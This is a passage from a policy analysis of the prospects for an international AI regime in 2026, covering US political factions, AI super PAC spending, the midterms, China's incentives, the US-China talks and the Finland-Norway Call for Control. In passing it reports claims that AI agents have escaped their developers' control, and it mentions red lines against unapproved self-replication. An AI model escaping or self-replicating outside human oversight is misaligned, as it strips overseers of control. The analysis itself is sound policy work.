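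Abroad, the administration objects to new institutions as well as new rules. Before G20 technology ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said Washington would ask the group not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that this would prevent rules without the US having to propose any of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers then reached a consensus that endorsed policies to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains among the agreement's other subjects.

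The outcome of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December was still open in early December. Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reports that negotiators had been working on a draft declaration since at least October. Global Governance Media's summit guide, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists "Supporting super intelligence" under its technology heading. The administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, so a declaration that endorses it would not necessarily endorse what proposals to ban superintelligence would prohibit.

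The G20 summit in Miami may matter more for who attends than for what is on its agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. An agreement that binds the United States and China, the two pivotal states, is more likely to begin at that meeting than in a text that twenty governments negotiate.

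### The factions

Both parties are split on AI, and the splits do not follow the usual line between left and right.

**Technology investors.** Sacks has the clearest objections to a regime. He thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that would entrench the leading companies at the expense of newer rivals, a process called regulatory capture. He adds that companies' motives are not purely altruistic, because they fear lawsuits if their models enable a serious cyberattack. He says a company frightened by its own unreleased model is free to slow down by itself: "I support your decision to be responsible."

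Sacks may be right about the motives, but his argument does not account for competition between companies. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why it asks for a common rule. Investors in this camp, such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, want light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Neither goal requires an agreement with another country. They might tolerate a ban on obviously dangerous uses, the lowest of Amodei's four levels, since it would cost them little. Their power is limited even among Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

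**China hawks.** Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in April 2026 to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military. His office's *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) justifies the bill on the grounds that the United States is in an arms race and "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority". Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts cosponsored the bill, as did Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen.

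The hawks disagree with the investors about chip sales, because a chipmaker earns money from customers whom Banks wants to cut off. The hawks also do not object in principle to government control of technology. They would probably accept a ban on narrow uses, and perhaps shared testing for biological weapons if it did not expose American models. They would be less likely to accept a speed limit, because they would have to trust China to keep it.

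**Populist conservatives.** Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, distrusts the large technology companies and has warned about AI's effects on workers and children. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit the most powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The bill corresponds to Amodei's second level, but only in the United States. Outside Congress, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

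Some populists are closer to Bernie Sanders than to Sacks on the danger of AI. But many on the populist right distrust international organisations, and it would be hard to persuade them to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres. They would be more likely to accept an agreement in which American officials inspect American sites and exchange evidence with China, although this would give China less reason to trust the results.

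**Safety-minded members.** Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI that would also override some state laws. Trahan plans two further bills in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. One would require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and the other would make clear that companies are liable when AI systems act harmfully. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.

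These members could support shared international testing without changing their position much, because their bills would create the testers and standards for it. That doesn't mean they would support a pause, since someone can think every powerful model needs a test and still want companies to build the next one.

**Progressives.** In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by far the strictest proposal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

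*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

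The bill's sponsors cite both loss of control over AI and corporate power. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders refers to recent cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and says "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future. He also worries about jobs. A 2025 report by his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports that in September Sanders called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence.

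The definition in the bill's summary is a serious weakness because it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and models that prove famous theorems and do a day of a programmer's work arguably meet it already. An opponent could say the bill orders the destruction of products people use every day, and may be right if the definition is read literally. A threshold in FLOP or specific capabilities would be easier to defend and to put in a treaty.

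Sanders and Casar are willing to impose very high costs on American industry. They are less clear about what the United States should do if another country cheats, since export controls are the only coercive measure the summary lists for use abroad. Soon after the announcement, the trade outlet Forkast noted that the proposal had no cosponsors and called it more of a legislative marker than a near-term threat.

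No faction has enough votes to ratify a treaty alone. Even if every progressive and safety-minded Democrat voted yes, the 11 Republican votes needed would have to come largely from hawks and populists. Hawks will ask whether the treaty keeps China behind, while populists may ask whether it gives power to foreigners. Some terms, such as strong international inspection, might reassure hawks about Chinese cheating but drive populists away.

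### Campaign money

Technology investors tried to deter politicians from opposing AI, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

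A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit but stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and was running for a House seat in New York City. Public First, which backed Bores, outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in that race, but he lost. The result was a poor test of support for AI safety because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on it. Sponsors of regulation did not lack money. Fortune (2026) cites a June tally of nearly $28 million from safety groups and $22 million from groups favouring faster innovation.

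Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election and spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats and reports that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

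Many of these candidates would have lost anyway in such a bad year for their party, so the results are weak evidence on whether AI money hurts a candidate. But a campaign fund of this kind works mainly by frightening members of Congress who have not yet voted on a bill, and after November they have less reason to be afraid. That helps proposals for testing and liability more than it helps a pause. Leading the Future wants light rules, and Public First's best-known corporate backer, Anthropic, wants frontier development to slow but rejects a halt, so a congressional candidate who campaigns on the Sanders-Casar bill cannot count on support from either network.

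### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and an estimated 259 of 435 House seats, according to NBC News. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks Trump might even sign it, because the defeat could lead him to replace the advisers who steered him into it, and because AI companies that fear a Democratic president in 2028 will soften their opposition.

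That prediction is probably too confident about both the Senate and Trump. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, told Stevenson that few senators are near the ideological centre, so a bill that can win four Republicans may have to move a long way from what Democrats want. Trump was no more receptive three days after the election, when he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, so in practice it would be nearly as hard as passing a treaty.

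Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could put AI rules into routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Such bills can survive a veto. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days because many Republicans wanted the rest of the bill. Rules on testing, or money for research into verification, could pass this way, but a training cap would be much too controversial.

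Democrats will also gain powers that do not need Trump's signature. Their committee chairs can subpoena documents and make company heads testify under oath, as Casar has already demanded. This may help the case for an international regime. Members who learn from sworn testimony how often models escape control, and how much compute the newest ones need, will be better able to judge a treaty than senators were in 1999, when they had two weeks to consider the nuclear test ban treaty.

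But the party's agenda is mostly domestic. Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, named protection from higher electricity bills as a priority for 2027. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency to police AI companies. Hashim, who is optimistic about legislation, writes that AI did not decide most votes. A senator who won on electricity prices has a mandate to restrict data centres but no particular reason to use political influence to pursue an agreement with China.

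### What could bring Trump to a deal

Trump acted on AI twice in June 2026, both times over the threat of a cyberattack. An agreement that starts with AI-driven hacking would therefore fit what he already believes. American and Chinese officials had the subject on their agenda in September. Such an agreement would reach only the first or second of Amodei's levels, but it would not require Trump to accept that AI could take over the world.

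The people around the president also influence his decisions. If a few phone calls in May were enough to narrow an order, different callers might widen the next one. His position is therefore less stable than it sounds in his speeches, and he could abandon a deal as quickly as he made it.

An incident would put more pressure on him than either of these. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support in Congress to overcome the president's opposition. Having called the danger a hoax, he would also have a strong interest in being seen to solve it. He could claim personal credit for an agreement he negotiated with Xi in person, but not for a treaty that came from the United Nations or Amodei. In the inequality, that credit is a side payment that requires China to give up almost nothing.

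If he changed his mind, he could deliver votes that a Democratic president would struggle to get. In 1988 the Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections on American soil, by 93 to 5. Obama's New START treaty on nuclear arms passed by only 71 to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. To help win their votes, Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A Democratic president seeking approval for an AI treaty in 2029 would probably have to promise similar spending, perhaps on military AI or chip factories.

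The usual worry about executive agreements, that a later president will drop them, is also weaker for a deal that Trump makes. A Democratic successor would have less reason to drop it than Trump had to drop the Paris agreement, since Democratic voters and the party's most active legislators want more control of AI. A later Republican president might be more likely to drop it.

### Would hawks accept a regime that keeps the United States ahead?

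Hawks have a reason to favor limits set while their country is ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and bound the other members not to acquire any, and the Senate approved it by 83 to 15 in 1969. A regime that preserved the American lead in AI might attract some of the same support.

Whether a limit would preserve the American lead depends on its form. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries slow to half speed, the gap in capability stays the same and China needs twelve months to close it instead of six. A fixed training cap would eliminate the lead, because the United States would have to stop at the ceiling and China would catch up when it got there. Hawks should therefore prefer a common speed limit to a cap like MIRI's, although MIRI's draft would leave the United States one advantage, since existing chips could stay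 in use and most of them are American.

The better a regime is for hawks, though, the less reason China has to sign it. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament in return for signing. Hawks who want to lock in a lead would have to offer China something too, and the obvious candidate is looser chip controls, which the OVERWATCH sponsors are trying to prevent.

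They can also slow China down with export controls, which require no bargain, no inspectors in American data centres and no limit on American training. An agreement therefore has to be better for them than a race with controls in place. Controls look less attractive if they leak or if strong models need fewer chips. Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its training runs is therefore a problem both for a strategy of withholding chips and for inspections that rely on counting them.

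Some hawks already support one part of verification. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that reports their location, and a regime would need much the same technology to find undeclared clusters. A treaty would also have to apply something similar to chips that stay in the United States, such as those in Virginia and Texas, and let China see the results.

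## What China wants from an agreement and what it refuses

Chinese officials speak more warmly about governing AI than Donald Trump does. President Xi Jinping said at both of his autumn meetings with Trump that AI must stay under human control, and his government has founded an international organisation to promote cooperation on AI. But none of the agreements China and the United States announced in the autumn of 2026 limits training runs, and Chinese officials reacted angrily when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. As the country in second place, China has reason to support limits that would let it catch up and to oppose those that would prevent it.

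### Frozen in second place

Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth −100, and parity is worth 0. If China has a 30% chance of overtaking the United States, its expected value from racing is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the danger of a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
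| The race goes on | +40 | −40 |
| Both slow down and the United States stays ahead for good | +100 | −100 |
| Both stop at the same ceiling | 0 | 0 |

China would prefer an equal ceiling to the race, and the race to a lasting freeze. The first preference holds as long as China's chance of overtaking is below a half, and the second holds as long as it has any chance at all.

Fear of a catastrophe can change the choice. China would accept the freeze if it valued the added safety at more than 60, and the United States would accept the ceiling if it valued the added safety at more than 40. The common speed limit that American hawks ought to prefer is therefore the version that China would be hardest to persuade to accept.

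The example is slightly exaggerated, since few leads are permanent and a slower race might give China time to find another way to overtake the United States. A training cap would also produce less parity than the example implies, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so American companies could run far more copies of an equally good model. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask for limits on total compute too, or for the right to buy more.

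A low cap on training compute would at least make China's chip shortage matter less for training. If H100s run at half their top speed, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 23,000 of them for 100 days. A 10^24 FLOP run, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 230, and Chinese companies can find 230 good chips without an American licence.

### Control, growth and open-weight models

The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A permit system for large training runs would therefore be a smaller step for Xi than for Trump, who rejects permits altogether. Xi also doesn't need 67 senators to approve a treaty, although he does depend on local governments and companies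 that have a lot of money at stake.

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". This is weaker evidence of worry about runaway AI than it looks in English, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The minister may have had foreign spies or domestic dissent in mind as much as runaway AI. A ministry worried about spies or dissent would also be among the least likely to welcome foreign inspectors.

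China's growth plans depend more on the spread of AI than on the size of the largest model. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A cap on training that left existing models in use would threaten those targets less than a shortage of chips to run models. Better models would still help growth, so G, the gains China would forgo, is lower than it might seem but well above zero.

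Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, give China influence that chip controls cannot easily take away. A foreign company that builds its products on a Chinese model gets used to Chinese tools. Xi has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community. A binding regime would probably restrict the release of the strongest open-weight models, because nobody can recall a published model or check what its users do with it. That would hurt China more than the United States, whose leading developers mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights.

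### The reply to Amodei's essay

Amodei wrote in September that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

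Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Stan points out that the Commerce Ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy and took it as further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony".

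The essay also came out at a bad moment, a few days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to ABC News, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use the method, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

All these replies criticize containment, but none rejects or endorses a limit on training itself. Amodei's combination of a slowdown and tighter chip controls matters because it could leave China further behind. An equal slowdown would leave the gap in capability unchanged. But if the United States slowed to half speed while tighter chip controls cut China to 40%, the gap would grow by about 1.2 months' worth of progress each year.

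Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the question this raises in Beijing: if the United States wants help with frontier safety while it withholds frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed several arms control treaties with it. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons, and the treaties did not require it to remain in second place.

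On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China now faces much of the containment that Amodei asked for without any of the slowdown. That makes it harder to argue in Beijing that a friendlier answer in September would have achieved anything.

### Officials, scholars and companies

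Chinese views differ more than these replies suggest. The nationalist Global Times chose the three researchers who commented on Amodei's essay in its report. Even they made different points, according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile because Amodei wants both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which hints at a commercial motive.

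Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". As a result, the more seriously companies that want a slowdown describe the danger, the more their proposals look to Chinese officials like moves by the American state.

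Some of China's best-known computer scientists have endorsed stricter limits than the ministries have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is close to the third of Amodei's four levels, a restraint on recursive self-improvement. Chinese scientists of this standing can reach senior officials, but they do not speak for the government.

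Chinese companies have been more concerned with access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that cover testing and transparency, but they did not promise to train smaller models.

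The ministries also have different priorities. In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The Commerce Ministry, which announced the first AI talks with the United States in September, complains about American monopoly. Trade negotiators would probably raise chip controls first.

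### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing.

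China says WAICO will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, a much looser purpose than a binding regime needs. Even if WAICO had powers to inspect and punish, it could not enforce a global cap, because those powers would apply only to its members, and the United States is not a founding member.

WAICO might still do useful work for a later treaty, such as agreeing on definitions or collecting incident reports. For now its value to China is mainly political. It gives China a permanent forum at home while the United States is asking the G20 not to create any new body to govern AI. If serious negotiations began, China could propose WAICO or the United Nations as the venue. The United States would almost certainly refuse WAICO and would not much like using the United Nations.

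### The talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the two countries' economic talks took up AI in September. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. That weekend in New York, economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

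Trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, so if they handled the AI talks, they could in principle swap a limit on AI for lower tariffs or more chips. But they are not experts on runaway AI, and a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could stop the talks.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes two items on AI: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

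The U.S. and Chinese governments used different terms for the technology in their public statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text says AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two statements side by side, and they also differ on whether the next exchange would happen "by" or "in" November. Such differences do no harm in a dialogue, but they would be a serious problem in a treaty, where a definition decides which training runs are illegal.

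Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest start on the second of Amodei's levels, although sharing methods falls well short of testing each other's models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

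It is unclear whether the November session took place as a separate meeting. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted that meeting as the next exchange.

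Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks.

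The best-known result of the meeting comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which is much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

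| Step in 2026 | What it obliges the governments to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Hold another exchange in or by November | Any limit on training or release |
| Incident channel (September) | Set up a way to contact each other | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows |
| Military crisis memorandum (September) | Conclude a text as soon as possible | The content of the text |
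| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Nothing | What the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military AI (November) | Keep a human in major military decisions, as a political promise | What counts as "major", and how either side would check |

Neither country gives up any compute, secrecy or speed under these terms. Such an agreement can still be useful, because officials who have dealt with each other for a year will find it easier to handle an accident. But it is not evidence that either government would accept an agreement that required giving up any of the three.

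### Would China never accept a cap?

People who think China would refuse limits on training can argue that it is behind, suspects the motives of those who propose limits, and has not offered one despite many opportunities. Xi's statements do not refute them, because a government can promise to keep AI under human control and still go on training larger models, as the Trump administration does. But the statements do show that Xi, unlike Trump, has not dismissed the danger as a hoax, so Xi could sign a treaty without retracting anything.

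China's record in arms control is better evidence, and it suggests an order of preferences like the one in the example above. In 2020, Washington pressed China to join nuclear talks with Russia, which would have meant accepting limits while its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, replied that China would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level, which he clearly did not expect. China had been readier to accept a limit in September 1996, when it signed the nuclear test ban less than two months after finishing a series of tests, though it still has not ratified the treaty.

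China has also accepted foreign inspectors, who have been visiting its chemical plants since it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. This shows that China does not refuse binding, verified limits on principle. But a training cap would be harder to accept, because chemical weapons were of little military use to a nuclear power, while frontier AI may turn out to be enormously useful.

The claim that China would never accept a limit is therefore too strong for an equal ceiling, though nearly right for a freeze that keeps the United States ahead. If China came to think it had a better than even chance of winning the race, it would lose this reason to prefer a ceiling, and American hawks might find one attractive.

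### Would chips or equal status buy one?

The published results of the 2026 talks contain no offer from either side to trade chips for a cap, though some optimists think China would accept such a trade. The best indirect evidence suggests otherwise. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne, he also reported "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

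If China were desperate for American chips, it would have ordered more. Chinese officials may want to protect their own chipmakers, or buyers may want only the best chip. Both also have good reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington blocked sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, announced in December that it would permit the H200, and tightened its restrictions in November 2026. Suppose steady access to chips is worth 30 to China in the units of the earlier examples, but its planners see only a one-in-three chance that access will last. The side payment T is then worth 10, which might not cover even the cost of inspection.

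Chipmaking equipment would be worth more because it would help China make good chips of its own. For the same reason, American hawks would fight harder to withhold it.

Chips are also an awkward thing to offer China because it could use them to break out of the agreement. To sell them safely, the United States would want each chip to report its location, as Senator Cotton's bill would require. But in July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Beijing would trust chips with tracking less than chips without it. A treaty could solve this problem if engineers from both countries designed the tracking together, though that would take time and a good deal of openness.

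Export controls can make an agreement more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States. If they cut China's chance of overtaking the United States from 30% to 10%, the value of the race to China falls from −40 to −80, and an equal ceiling looks much better. But the race is then worth 80 to the United States, which has less reason to accept a ceiling. Controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track than shipments of Nvidia's chips. They help bring about an agreement only if Washington is willing to trade them away, and Bessent described the president's position on them as "a very firm line".

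Equal status would be an easier concession for Washington. Chinese accounts of both autumn summits stress "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and MIRI's draft would make China a founding member of the executive council alongside the United States. China would probably insist on such a seat, but an equal vote does not compensate for a permanent gap in capability. China would find an equal ceiling with few extra chips more attractive than a freeze that preserved the gap, even if the freeze came with a generous supply of chips.

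An offer of chips will also lose value over time. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", the loss will be slow, and an American president could still trade chips for concessions in 2029. If the missing orders mean that Chinese chips are already nearly good enough, the best time to make the offer has probably passed.

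## Why Europe, middle powers and developing countries differ

Most governments have no company that could train a frontier model, so they would give up far less than the United States or China by accepting a limit on training. In the inequality above, G, the gains a state forgoes by limiting its own training, is close to zero for them. L is as large for them as for any other state, because a catastrophe would hurt them just as much.

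Favouring a regime and joining it are different decisions, though. If China refuses, the regime fails, so China's signature is worth the whole reduction in risk. If Latvia refuses, hardly anything changes. Latvia gets the added safety either way, and a secret training run abroad would hurt it whether or not it had signed. Most of the inequality then drops out, and a small state should join only if

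T > G + I

Governments in these countries would give up few gains by joining, but others must still offer them enough to outweigh those losses and the trouble of inspection. One would therefore expect them to praise limits readily, but to ask for chips, models or expertise before accepting duties of their own. Their statements in late 2026 mostly fit this expectation.

Some of them also have reasons to object, the most immediate being their dependence on others for access to models. According to an opinion article in UN Today, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and chose about 40 technology firms and some institutions to receive it, without any government mandate. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two other Anthropic models for more than two weeks, and foreign companies that relied on them had no say. A regime in which two governments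 decide who may train would write that dependence into law, unless it also gave members a right to use the models.

Investment is another worry. In July 2025 OpenAI and two partners announced a data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Norway's government helped lead the September appeal for control of frontier AI, and in November it signed a statement with Britain that covers cooperation on computing infrastructure and exchanges on testing and AI security. That statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations, and neither does most of what these states have signed.

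The objection hardest to resolve with concessions is that a limit could make permanent the gap between today's AI leaders and other countries. India has always refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. It first tested a weapon in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear power under the treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". A training cap is more equal on paper because it would bind the leaders too, but they would keep their existing models, most of the chips and the people who know how to use them.

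### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

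Other counts differ. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, gives 22 countries, but that is the number of leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission. That count may include a country that joined overnight, since the appeal stayed open, or it may come from taking the Commission off the list of 22 and overlooking that Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

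The signers ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

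Nothing in the appeal is binding. The testing is supposed to be mandatory, but no signer promises to pass a law requiring it. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but the text does not specify what the meeting could decide. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes the appeal as a call for binding government oversight, which goes beyond what the leaders signed.

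The Call is at the second level of Amodei's scale, shared testing. Støre went a little further at the launch. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), quotes him as saying that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. That is an argument for pacing, which the text he signed does not demand.

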